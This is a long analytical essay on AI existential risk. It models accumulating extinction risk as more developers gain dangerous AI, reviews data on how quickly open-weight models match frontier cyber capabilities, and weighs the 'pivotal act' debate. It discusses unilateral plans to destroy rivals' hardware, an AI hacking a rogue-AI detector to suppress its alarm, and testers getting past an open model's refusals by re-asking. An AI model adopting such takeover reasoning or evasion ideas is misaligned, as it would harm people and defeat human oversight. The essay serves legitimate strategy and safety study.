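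Much of the list still applies after this rewriting. Item 5, on the trade-off between safe and useful systems, is already a claim about competitiveness. So is item 24, if a corrigible AI would have to work against the kind of reasoning that makes an AI capable. The difficulties of training become reasons why an aligned system would cost more or do less than one built carelessly. The DeepMind team drew seven cruxes from the most disputed items, and one is close to this question of competitiveness: how much more an aligned AGI would cost than an unaligned one. Another is how powerful a system or plan must be to save the world, a question Christiano's version is meant to avoid.

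Bensinger replied that competitiveness was not the main crux. On his model, even if people could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, they would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die, because equal capability is not enough when attackers have the advantage. His reply relies on the no-containment premise much more heavily than the list does. The list's supporting items are about unaligned AIs cooperating, but Bensinger needs the stronger claim that a defender with equally good AI loses.

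Christiano did not deny that some such problem might arise eventually. He argued that five years is the wrong measure if AIs are doing most of the thinking, because a society could do centuries of work on its defences, laws and treaties in that time. On the longest of those timescales, he expected stronger general agreements and perhaps a strong world government. He thought these were more likely to come from gradual political change or conflict among states than from an AI laboratory taking over the world, and he complained that nobody had argued for the opposite view. He also objected to the suggestion that misaligned systems would have to "just happen" not to find a way to kill everyone, since people could say the same about terrorists while ignoring everything states do to stop them.

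Another participant thought both of them had missed the real source of the argument, Yudkowsky's belief in a hard takeoff, in which a single AI very rapidly gains enormous power over the rest of the world. If a hard takeoff is likely, somebody must pre-empt it, and a safe design has strategic value only if it can concretely help do that. Many aligned systems of ordinary strength would not help. This explanation is simpler than the seven premises, and it accounts for why the no-containment and single-actor premises tend to go together, since a sudden jump would both defeat the defenders and give the first builder a lead worth using.

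Christiano replied that without such a jump, slightly less powerful AIs will already have taken the easy opportunities by the time powerful ones arrive, so an actor will need competitive AI to do anything pivotal. A laboratory in that world could not use a safe but less capable system to overrule everyone else. Nobody would get the opportunity that the single-actor premise describes, and new developers would keep building powerful AI.

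## How the spread of AI capability becomes a deadline

People can face a deadline for solving alignment even if no leader is racing to finish before a rival catches up. If some risk of extinction recurs every year and nobody reduces it, the chance of escaping it every time shrinks towards zero. Yudkowsky adds in items 4 and 5 that the risk grows, because weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous AI.

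AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a version of this argument that does not involve a leader. In this version, some technologies may let small groups cause vast destruction without giving anyone else a defence. Some people would like to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so for other ends, and advanced AI may be such a technology or may produce one. The main objection on the list is that this seems to raise the chance of catastrophe, but not massively. Yudkowsky's version requires only careless people, not malicious ones. The size of the increase in risk depends on how many groups have the power, how often one of them loses control of it, and how often the rest of the world copes.

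### Adding up the risk

Let n be the number of actors able to run an AI of dangerous capability, p the yearly chance that any one of them runs such an AI unaligned, and d the chance that other actors and their defences contain it. All three can change over time. The chance that humanity survives until year T is then

survival(T) = exp( −∫₀ᵀ n(t) × p(t) × (1 − d(t)) dt )

The product n × p × (1 − d) is the rate of fatal failures per year. The exponential comes from dividing the period into very short steps. The chance of surviving one step is 1 − (rate × step length). People survive the period only if they survive every step, so these chances multiply, and as the steps get shorter the product approaches the exponential above. Because p is a rate, a p of 5% means a 4.9% chance of failure in a year.

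The table gives five cases, all with p at 5% a year. The numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Capable actors (n) | Chance of containment (d) | Survival over ten years | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | None | 5% | Towards zero |
| Six | 90% | 74% | Towards zero |
| Six, doubling every two years | 90% | 7% | Towards zero |
| Six, doubling every two years | 90% at first; the undefended share (1 − d) halves every year | 92% | 92% |
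| One | None | 61% | Towards zero |

No actor in these cases tries to stop another, and the chance of survival still falls towards zero in four of them. With 90% containment and a growing number of actors, it is 92% after two years and 77% after four, but it falls below half before the seventh year and to 7% by the tenth. People who judged the danger by the first few years would conclude that their defences were working.

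The one-actor case matters most for anyone who suspects that the deadline assumes a winner. This actor has won in the sense that it has no rivals, but the risk still accumulates because it keeps running AIs that may be unaligned. After a century, the chance of survival is below 1%. Having no rivals helps only by keeping n small, so the actor must also reduce its own p.

Humanity leaves the acute risk period only if the integral of the risk rate stays finite over an unlimited future, so that the probability of survival levels off above zero. Any constant rate, however low, eventually brings that probability close to zero. If the number of actors doubles every two years, p × (1 − d) therefore has to halve more often than every two years. If it halved exactly every two years, the overall rate would stay constant, and the probability of survival would be 74% after ten years and still falling.

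A finite integral is a stricter condition than people need in practice. If the rate starts at 3% a year and falls as 3% divided by one plus the number of years elapsed, its integral is infinite, so the chance of survival tends to zero. But it falls so slowly that the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 81%.

### What each strategy changes

A pivotal act removes every rival from n, or raises d close to 100%, in a single step, but it adds a one-off chance q that the AI performing the act kills everyone. The overall chance of survival is then (1 − q) times the chance of surviving both the risk that built up before the act and any that remains afterwards. If the act happened at once and ended the danger completely, the chance of survival would be 1 − q.

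Whether that bargain is good depends on the alternative. Six actors with no defence leave a 5% chance of survival over ten years, so an act with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still double the chance of survival. If the undefended share halves every year, the same act would make survival far less likely, and no act would be worth attempting unless q were below about 8%. Yudkowsky's low standard for success is reasonable if the background risk resembles the first case, but reckless if it resembles the second. He therefore has to establish his estimate of the background risk before he can argue for the act.

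The leader also has to decide when to act. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of success today, that another year of research would raise this to 60%, and that success would end the danger. If five rivals each pose a yearly risk of 5% and nobody has a defence, the chance of getting through the year without a disaster is about 78%. Waiting then lowers the leader's overall chance to about 47%, so it should act now. With a single rival, waiting raises the chance to 57%, so the leader should wait. The leader's deadline is the point after which another year of research would lower its overall chance of success, and it comes sooner when there are more rivals.

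The alternatives to a pivotal act change other terms. If many actors defended themselves with aligned AIs, they would raise d without limiting n, so their defences would have to improve faster than the number of builders grows. Incremental safety work would lower p as builders copied better methods, and might raise d if people survived early failures and learned from them. An international halt would cap n, or reduce it to the few builders who evade the halt. If the halt lapsed without any progress, the integral would resume from where it stopped. Yudkowsky makes this complaint in item 4 about powerful actors who hold back together, but it has less force if people use the time to lower p or raise d.

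Some builders may also create more risk than others. Five careful builders at 1% a year each and one reckless builder at 25% add up to the same 30% as six builders at 5% each. But stopping the reckless one would raise the chance of surviving ten years from 5% to 61%, while stopping a careful one would barely change it. If a few builders create most of the risk, preventing most of it does not require anyone to stop every builder in the world.

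### Failures with a common cause

The formula's weakest assumption is that each failure is independent of the others. AI builders copy each other's methods, so the usual way of aligning an AI will probably either work for most of them or fail for most.

Suppose there is an even chance that the common method works perfectly, so that p is zero for everyone, and an even chance that it is poor, so that p is 10%. The average is 5%, as in the table. But with six actors and no defence, the chance of surviving ten years is about 50% instead of 5%, and it stays near 50% indefinitely. Adding more actors hardly changes the result, because survival depends almost entirely on whether the method works.

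The same ambiguity affects d. A d of 90% might mean that the world's defences stop nine attacks out of ten, with each outcome independent of the others, or that an observer is 90% confident that the defences can stop every attack. With six actors, the formula gives a 74% chance of containment over ten years on the first interpretation. On the second, the chance is about 90%, and it barely falls if the number of actors doubles every two years. Forecasters who give a single percentage for the chance of containment rarely make clear which they mean, though the long-run chance depends almost entirely on it.

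A failure could also make the next one more or less likely. A contained disaster might frighten governments into closing laboratories, which would lower both n and p. An escaped AI might corrupt other developers' systems, which would raise p for all of them. In the formula, p and d can change over time, but not in response to earlier events.

Correlation is little comfort to someone who thinks that no available method works, a view close to Yudkowsky's. If each builder has, say, one fatal failure a year on average and nobody has a defence, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving the first year with a single builder and less than a 1% chance of surviving five. The deadline then falls soon after the first builder becomes able to run a dangerous AI, and the spread to others matters mainly because they could go ahead even if the leader held back. The spread premise matters most to the argument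 at intermediate values of p, where the risk from one cautious builder might be tolerable for decades but the risk from forty would not be.

### How soon other developers catch up

Nobody can directly test the forecast in item 4, that five more actors will follow the leader within two years, but we can see how quickly developers have matched the AI of the past few years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025. By late April 2026, less than nine months later, at least five other developers had models that scored as high or higher: Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. The Chinese company Z.ai was within a tenth of a point. The uncertainty in the scores is larger than some of these differences, but on this measure two years was too long an estimate.

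The error makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the number of capable actors rises steadily from one to six and then stops, with p at 5% and no defence. If the rise takes two years, the chance of surviving ten years is 6%, and if it takes eight and a half months, the chance is 5%. The speed matters more for a leader that plans to act before the others arrive, because the faster rise removes about two-thirds of its time.

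Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which affects n differently. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor its users and cut them off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The relevant lag is then the time between a closed model and the first open-weight model that matches it.

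Epoch found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models in the world, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. Epoch warned that it may be underestimating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

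*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports the first warning. Across 17 benchmarks, it measures how long open models took to match each score after a closed model reached it. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because developers of open models train towards the public tests, either on purpose or because the questions leak into their data. Outside companies that serve open models to private testers may also run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and have grown since. These figures offer little support for the idea that open models are about to catch the leaders, but even ten months is well under Yudkowsky's two years.

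Skill at cyberattacks is a better guide to danger than general benchmarks, because breaking into computers is one of the routes to catastrophe in item 3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months before. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer examples. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

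Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research put the lag on offensive cyber tasks at about 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run of AISI's long test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards did not hinder the testers much either. When V4-Pro refused a task, they asked again a few times.

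Chinese developers build most of the leading open models, so how far they trail American laboratories matters too. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

### The cost of catching up

In item 4, Yudkowsky assumes that later builders will need a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. In total resources, the leading companies are pulling far ahead of most others. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. He asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference by being more efficient.

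He doubts that they can invent better methods faster, since experiments consume most of a laboratory's computing power and the richer companies can pay for the best researchers. Copying helps. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, and several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep advancing during the months a copier spends training its own model.

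Training on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, often loosely called distillation, favours the poorer company much more clearly. It does not take much data. A developer can distil R1 with about four billion tokens (fragments of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but does not remove it. Beren (2026, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*) thinks its effect is oversold and rejects the claim that Chinese progress would slow substantially without access to American models. If Beren is right, leading companies cannot delay their rivals much by guarding their models' outputs.

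Ho asks whether poorer companies can keep up with a moving frontier. Item 4 requires only that they reach a fixed level some time after the leader has passed it, which is much easier because the computing needed to reach a given level keeps falling. By Epoch's estimates, training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher on the same index after training with less than a sixth as many. That would mean the computing needed for a fixed level halves about every eight months. This is a crude estimate from two models, and it counts only the final training runs, not the experiments that came before them.

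At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power and no growth in its budget would need a little over two years to reach the leader's current level, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. The measured lags are shorter, presumably because followers also copy the leaders and increase their budgets. Epoch reported in August 2025 that even models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

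A few companies still own most of the largest computing clusters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names Google as the biggest owner of AI computing power in April 2026, thanks to chips of its own design. Ho expects the leading American companies to have data centres with millions of chips soon, and export controls and limited domestic production to hold Chinese companies back for perhaps two or three years. If a dangerous AI needs a cluster of that size, then Yudkowsky's remark that GPUs are everywhere is misleading, and only a handful of actors will count towards n for some time. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling, so concentration only delays the spread, for an uncertain length of time. Concentration might also make an international halt easier to enforce, because large clusters are easier to find.

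### Why a lag on benchmarks is not a lag in danger

All these measurements estimate how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The deadline in item 4 depends on how long the followers will take to reach where the leaders are now, which can be very different if the leaders have just made a large jump. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was four to five months behind the best American models. But the blogger projected the trend of Chinese models forward and expected them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in March 2027, eleven months after its release. This is one person's extrapolation, with a margin of several months either way, but AISI similarly warned that the lag it had measured was no guide to whether open models would repeat the jumps in cyber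 capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring of 2026.

Results since then suggest that the jump was real. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In joint tests by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from helping with attacks.

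The tests may also be misleading. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that Epoch's index and CAISI's evaluations both give an incomplete picture because they run models in simple standard setups instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use. A different setup might widen or narrow the gap. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who notice and respond to an intruder, so a model could do well there and fail against a company with a competent security team.

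No one knows what benchmark score would correspond to the critical level in item 3, or whether the last step towards it will be gradual. Destroying the world may take a single exceptionally able AI, which a follower could match by training an equally good model. But if it takes a very large number of copies working together for months, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power may be unable to run enough of them, even if its model is just as good. Scaling01 makes this point about a conflict between states, where the number and speed of the copies would matter as well as their quality.

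Ho also suggests that the lag could lengthen. The leading companies can use more copies of the best AIs to speed up their research, and he expects this advantage to grow from a small effect into a large one within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In that case the leader would have longer to act alone, as the single-actor premise requires, and the builders who follow would take longer to become dangerous.

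The level at which an AI becomes dangerous to everyone also depends on what everyone else has by then. A model that could have overwhelmed the world's computer networks in January might be a nuisance in August if defenders have since used stronger AIs to repair their software. For such capabilities, a seven-month lag helps the defenders, and an additional builder at last year's level adds little risk. Other capabilities, such as designing a pathogen, may be nearly as deadly however far ahead the defenders are. For those, each new builder adds its full share of risk, and a short lag brings the deadline closer.

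## Whether the act must be done by a single actor

In item 6, Yudkowsky wants whoever leads in AGI to use a short lead to stop everybody else. Andrew Critch objected in two 2022 posts that this plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. He accepts much of the reasoning behind it, including that AGI could cause human extinction unless people align it with great care, and that if one group builds a safe AGI while other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. His only amendment is that "the world", rather than the group, would be allowing those projects to carry on. He had heard dozens of people conclude from these premises that the first group should build weapons to destroy everybody else's hardware, and at least a dozen had told him so in earnest.

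Critch thinks the inference fails because the group that has AGI does not have to end the danger itself. Before it gets that far, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone. Of the seven premises, he accepts the need for prevention and rejects the single-actor premise. He also expects demonstrations to weaken the no-agreement premise. This is the more doubtful part of his case, and several critics attacked it.

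### The harm in planning it

Critch uses "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A laboratory might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their chips, or generate mass media campaigns to get them legally shut down. It might also demonstrate any of these powers and tell its competitors to stop "or else". Critch asks what an organisation would be like if it spent years preparing to do this.

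A team planning to carry out the act alone would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and might mistake a recruit with ordinary opinions for someone about to betray the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or learn to defend themselves. Critch expects this to make rash decisions hard to stop. The employer would also have reason to be nervous, since a person willing to break into other companies for the greater good might steal an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company that developed it.

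People who left would also tell other laboratories about the plan. Those laboratories would then have reason to hurry, because they would want to keep some control over the future and would fear for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Critch predicts that everyone would become more desperate and less careful.

The previous section's model of accumulating risk illustrates how large the damage could be. If six builders each run a 5% yearly risk of a fatal failure, with no defence, they have a 55% chance of getting through two years. If fear of one another raised each builder's risk to 8%, that chance would fall to 38%, even if no builder had attacked another. These figures are invented, and Critch gives none of his own. He cites no laboratory that went through this process, and he was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy.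 His mechanism is a prediction about how people behave, though not a far-fetched one. It also depends on the rivals believing that the plan might work.

He opposes AGI developers planning to build and use the weapons, but not the weapons themselves. He thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country were building one unsafely.

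### The immune system

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many institutions could change humanity's course together through a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", the secure internet with devices that shut down rogue AI. The system would cover satellites and everyday connected devices, and the shutdown devices would be non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters.

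He claims that doing it this way is safer because the change happens piece by piece and nobody alters the whole world at once. He also claims it is easier because nobody has to alarm everyone else or staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He grants that it involves a great many coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

Critch quotes with approval item 7's claim that no passively safe AI could stop all the others, and he takes it as a reason why no single actor should try. Yudkowsky takes the same claim as a reason why the single actor needs a dangerous AI. The claim therefore doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether one actor must hold the necessary power.

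Yudkowsky replied to the first post that emergency hardware-destroying capabilities of this kind were obviously impossible in real life, and that he would change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch brought them about. In reply to the second, he asked how secure "way more secure" was and whether it covered flaws in the chips themselves. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would inflict on countries that refused, whether drones would kill political leaders who objected, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary, and that a vague proposal sounds less scary only because it is vague.

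Calling this a "dictatorship" assumes the point in dispute, since in Critch's version each state would act within its own borders. But the question about countries that refuse is a good one, and Critch's post does not answer it. Other commenters raised it too. One suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter amounts to a missile with a small explosion, and asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. The same commenter worried that every false alarm would mean a launch.

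They also disagreed about whether an AI could hack such a system. One participant said that engineers can build computers that are very hard to attack, with unmodifiable code, several machines that check each other's results, and little outside contact. Another answered that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be so simple, because it would have to take in huge amounts of data from untrusted machines and run software that somebody kept updating. An AI that hacked the detector could suppress the alarm while it moved to shielded computers, or send false signals that the emitters had fired.

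These objections weaken the example more than the idea of a pivotal process. Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how it might come about. But whether it would be enough is one of the main things in dispute. Yudkowsky leaves a similar gap by not naming the easier act he has in mind. Neither has described a way of ending the acute risk period in enough detail for anyone to check that it would work.

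### Wentworth's comparison

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that Critch had listed the costs of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing that plan with aiming for a joint one. He wrote that the relevant question is which plan would reduce the chance of extinction more. He accepted that the intention to act alone would cause problems, but thought it made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", which outweighed everything else. He thought the world's governments were unlikely to act together on AI when they had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

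Critch replied that Wentworth was still analysing the act in isolation, ignoring the fear and panic that a project would cause while working towards it. That is a fair description of many discussions of pivotal acts, but it doesn't compare the single-actor route with the joint one. Critch's second post comes closer by giving reasons to think the joint route is safer and easier, but it doesn't estimate how likely either route is to succeed.

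Wentworth's estimate of "multiple orders of magnitude" makes the joint route at least a hundred times less likely than the lone-laboratory route. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the joint route can have at most a 1% chance, and if a lone laboratory has a 10% chance, the joint route has at most 0.1%. The claim depends mostly on a political judgement that major governments will almost certainly fail to cooperate, for which he offers one discouraging precedent.

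The comparison also depends on how badly things would go if nobody attempted either plan. Suppose the intention to act alone reduces the world's chance of survival by a fifth, through fear and haste, but gives a 10% chance of an act that ends the danger. If the world's chance was 5%, the plan raises it to almost 14%. If the chance was 70%, the plan lowers it to about 60%, because the fear and haste do their damage in cases where people would otherwise have survived, and those cases are much more common. One commenter saw this as a crux of the dispute. People will favour acts that make the outcome more variable only if they think doom is nearly certain.

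Rob Bensinger made the related point that a "safer" policy may make a bad outcome less likely to result from one's own actions, or less likely to happen at all. His example was the American drug regulator, which restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. He only mildly doubted that projects would do less damage if they gave up pivotal acts, but he doubted much more that humanity would be better off.

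He worried mainly about time. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first one, unless somebody finished a pivotal act or process first, and he expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Extra steps and partners would slow the careful projects further and make a plan harder to inspect, since each one adds a place where the plan can fail. Critch would presumably reply that partners also stop racing, so a process with more members may have more time. Bensinger allowed that people should choose a process if that turned out to be the likeliest plan. But he opposed stigmatizing discussion of pivotal acts, even for somebody who thought there was only a 10% chance that one would prove necessary.

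The opposing complaint was that talk of pivotal acts already narrows the discussion. The commenter who had raised the point about doom gave the example of a process with an 80% chance of getting a further 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. This process would not count as a candidate under the definition of a pivotal act, although several shifts of that size might together change the course of events. Which way of talking is better depends on whether partial gains in safety can add up, and neither Critch nor his critics settled that.

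### Acting without having planned to

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to perform a pivotal act might be a bad idea. But he thought a developer that unexpectedly found itself able to build an AI that could destroy all competing projects would have learned that AGI had arrived, that capabilities could jump quickly, and that regulation had failed to prevent this situation. He suggested a norm that a good person who stumbles into that situation should take the opportunity.

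He didn't think the norm would speed up the race. People who want power can act without anybody's approval, so the norm would change the behaviour only of people who care about humanity's future. Those people should be equally happy for any other good person to act, so they have no reason to race each other. He did worry that somebody might rush ahead with an unaligned AI, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could deal with this. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased.

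Suppose several teams become able to end the danger at about the same time, any of them can act alone, and each estimates whether its own AI is aligned. If each team independently has a 10% chance of badly overestimating its AI, the chance that at least one of five teams does is 41%. The team that acts first will tend to be the most mistaken, even if all five are honest and competent. A norm of each good team relying on its own calculation makes this worse. Requiring a team to convince the others first would help, and would make the act closer to a joint decision.

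Critch's argument about fear also applies to a published norm. A rival laboratory would know that the norm allowed any group that considered itself good to destroy the laboratory's hardware, and nearly every group considers itself good. The norm would frighten rivals less than a company openly founded to carry out such attacks, because nobody would be recruiting or equipping for one in advance. But that lack of preparation is also a drawback. Bensinger thought disaster was much more likely if people rushed into such a plan at the last minute than if they had debated it for decades.

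### What the winner would have to become

Wentworth once compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as claimed, he would release it without waiting a decade or more for governments to approve it. The comparison leaves out the power held by whoever carries out the act. People made immune would owe the virus's inventor nothing and have no further reason to fear the inventor, but a team that could stop every AI project on Earth would still have that ability afterward.

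In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects to relying on a single actor. Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve a laboratory that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it for a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano argues that the same hard power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is.

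The objection applies even if the laboratory's leaders intend only to melt GPUs, because a government has to judge what they could do, and Yudkowsky has conceded that the machines could do much more. One of his questioners expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the act occurred. A government that learned of the plan beforehand would have reason to intervene earlier.

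A commenter on Critch's first post argued that melting the GPUs would make every government on Earth regard the team as an enemy. The team would have to be able to defend itself against all the world's armed forces or be destroyed. It would also have to keep countries from rebuilding their chip factories and resuming AI development in a more hostile mood. To do this without letting society collapse, it would have to become the government or bring existing governments under its influence. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one, although a pivotal act was supposed to be attractive because the AI's builders would not have to solve alignment in full.

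Defenders replied that melting the GPUs was never enough by itself. They suggested AI-driven propaganda, which might not antagonise governments, or microscopic machines that destroy GPUs, resist eradication and otherwise do almost nothing. The commenter counted mass persuasion as another way of ruling the world, and expected chip designers to find ways around the machines. In *We should think about the pivotal act again*, written after the release of GPT-5, Otto Barten similarly argues that the idea focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures.

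This objection weakens the case for a lone actor because the AI would have to overcome everyone who resists the team that controls it, as well as stop dangerous projects. Overcoming that resistance may well be the harder job, and it is necessary only because the team acted without consent. A group of governments that stopped projects within their own borders would avoid most of it. A leader who acts alone avoids negotiations but needs a more dangerous AI, which makes the difficulty in item 9 worse.

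One defender of pivotal acts imagined an act that did not rely on physical force. An aligned AGI would help create fast emulations of human minds, which would then design a fully aligned AI that could honestly persuade the world to step back. The defender thought this might work if the developers had enough of a lead, but later came to prefer international agreements and research into enhancing human abilities, believing that nobody was likely to align even the first AGI in time.

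### Deadlines inside the winner

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that even if the act succeeds and no rival can ever threaten the winner again, a deadline may still arise inside the winning group. His scenario favours the winner in almost every respect. A group of people enhance their own intelligence, generation by generation, and test each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them calm and sane, gives them unlimited time to think, and permanently removes any danger from other projects.

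A majority of the group can vote to launch a "sovereign" AI that will reorganise the world according to a goal they choose. A majority can also take away a member's vote, as a safeguard against side effects. The group plans to study the goal at length before launching, but the latest generation notices that the enhancement has changed its values. The others could discover this at any time and take away its members' votes, leaving people with different values to settle all the details of the sovereign AI. The latest generation therefore has a reason to launch at once, using a popular proposal that nobody has analysed properly. Its members are also the most capable minds in existence and probably good at persuasion, and they can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because the next generation might change in worse ways.

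The danger is that the goal has a flaw nobody notices, since the limited AI guarantees that the group will achieve whatever goal it chooses. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This version gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and the most influence to those who want to do the most harm. He reports that this went unnoticed for years although the proposal was prominent. People who can build an AI that pursues a goal may not be able to see what is wrong with the goal.

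He also gives a simpler case, with no rival laboratory and no need for deception, in which a large population controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign AI only with a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One goal has enough support now, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support stood at 72% and fell by one point a year, the majority would have a little over five years to act.

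The elaborate scenario is improbable, as its author admits, because every added detail makes it less likely, but it does show that an absence of rivals does not guarantee time. The referendum is more worrying because it requires only ordinary politics and a vote that cannot be undone. A rule against launching anything for a century would remove the pressure, provided that a shrinking majority could not repeal it. In the earlier formula, a winner reduces the number of builders to one, but internal pressure can keep that builder's yearly risk high.

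Cederborg originally titled the post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Martin Randall replied that Arbital counts uploading researchers as a pivotal act even though they might fail. Another commenter added that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. This complicates item 6. If a pivotal act only has to stop other builders, a leader can succeed at it and still face a deadline, but if it has to buy enough time to finish the work, the leader cannot know beforehand that it is doing what the argument requires.

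### Several actors instead of one

One commenter on Critch's first post suggested that any realistic strategy needs some mixture of technical and political ability. A person who could build a perfectly aligned and immensely powerful AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no technical ability. Everyone else needs both, and having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch liked this framing. This tradeoff also explains how item 6 changes when the actor does.

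If the several actors are AI laboratories, most of the item still holds. Three companies acting together have no more right than one to disable a foreign data centre, and states would feel threatened if the companies gained a decisive strategic advantage. The companies would still need an AI too capable to be passively safe, and would have to align it on the first critical try. They would gain time, because former rivals would be inside the agreement. In the earlier example, if an agreement restrained four of the five rivals, the leader would do better to spend another year on research than to act at once.

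If the actors are the governments that have most of the world's large computing clusters on their territory, much less remains to be done, because they don't need an AI to find the buildings or cut off the electricity. They still have to act before somebody builds the fatal AGI, but only holdouts could be the evenly matched opponents that item 7 assumes. One commenter described a worldwide agreement to perform a pivotal act as "just regulation" and added that sending machines to enforce it everywhere would essentially be an act of war against any country that had not signed. How much force the governments need, and whether they need an AI to supply it, depends on who the holdouts are and how much computing power those holdouts have.

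Better advice might also help laboratories and states cooperate. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects each major participant to have superhuman advisers, which could see that a winner-take-all contest would probably end in disaster and that a cooperative arrangement was available. This is plausible if such an arrangement exists and the parties can check that others are keeping to it. If they cannot check, equally good advisers might recommend striking first.

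Internal deadlines would remain whether one actor or several ended the danger, and having several might make them more pressing. In a reply to readers, Cederborg imagined that the United Nations Security Council had authorised the AI that ended the danger, and that a worldwide electorate would choose the next AI's goal. The voters still had to choose in a hurry. A coalition of states would have factions from the start, whereas his enhanced humans acquired theirs by accident, and each state would know roughly when its influence was due to decline.

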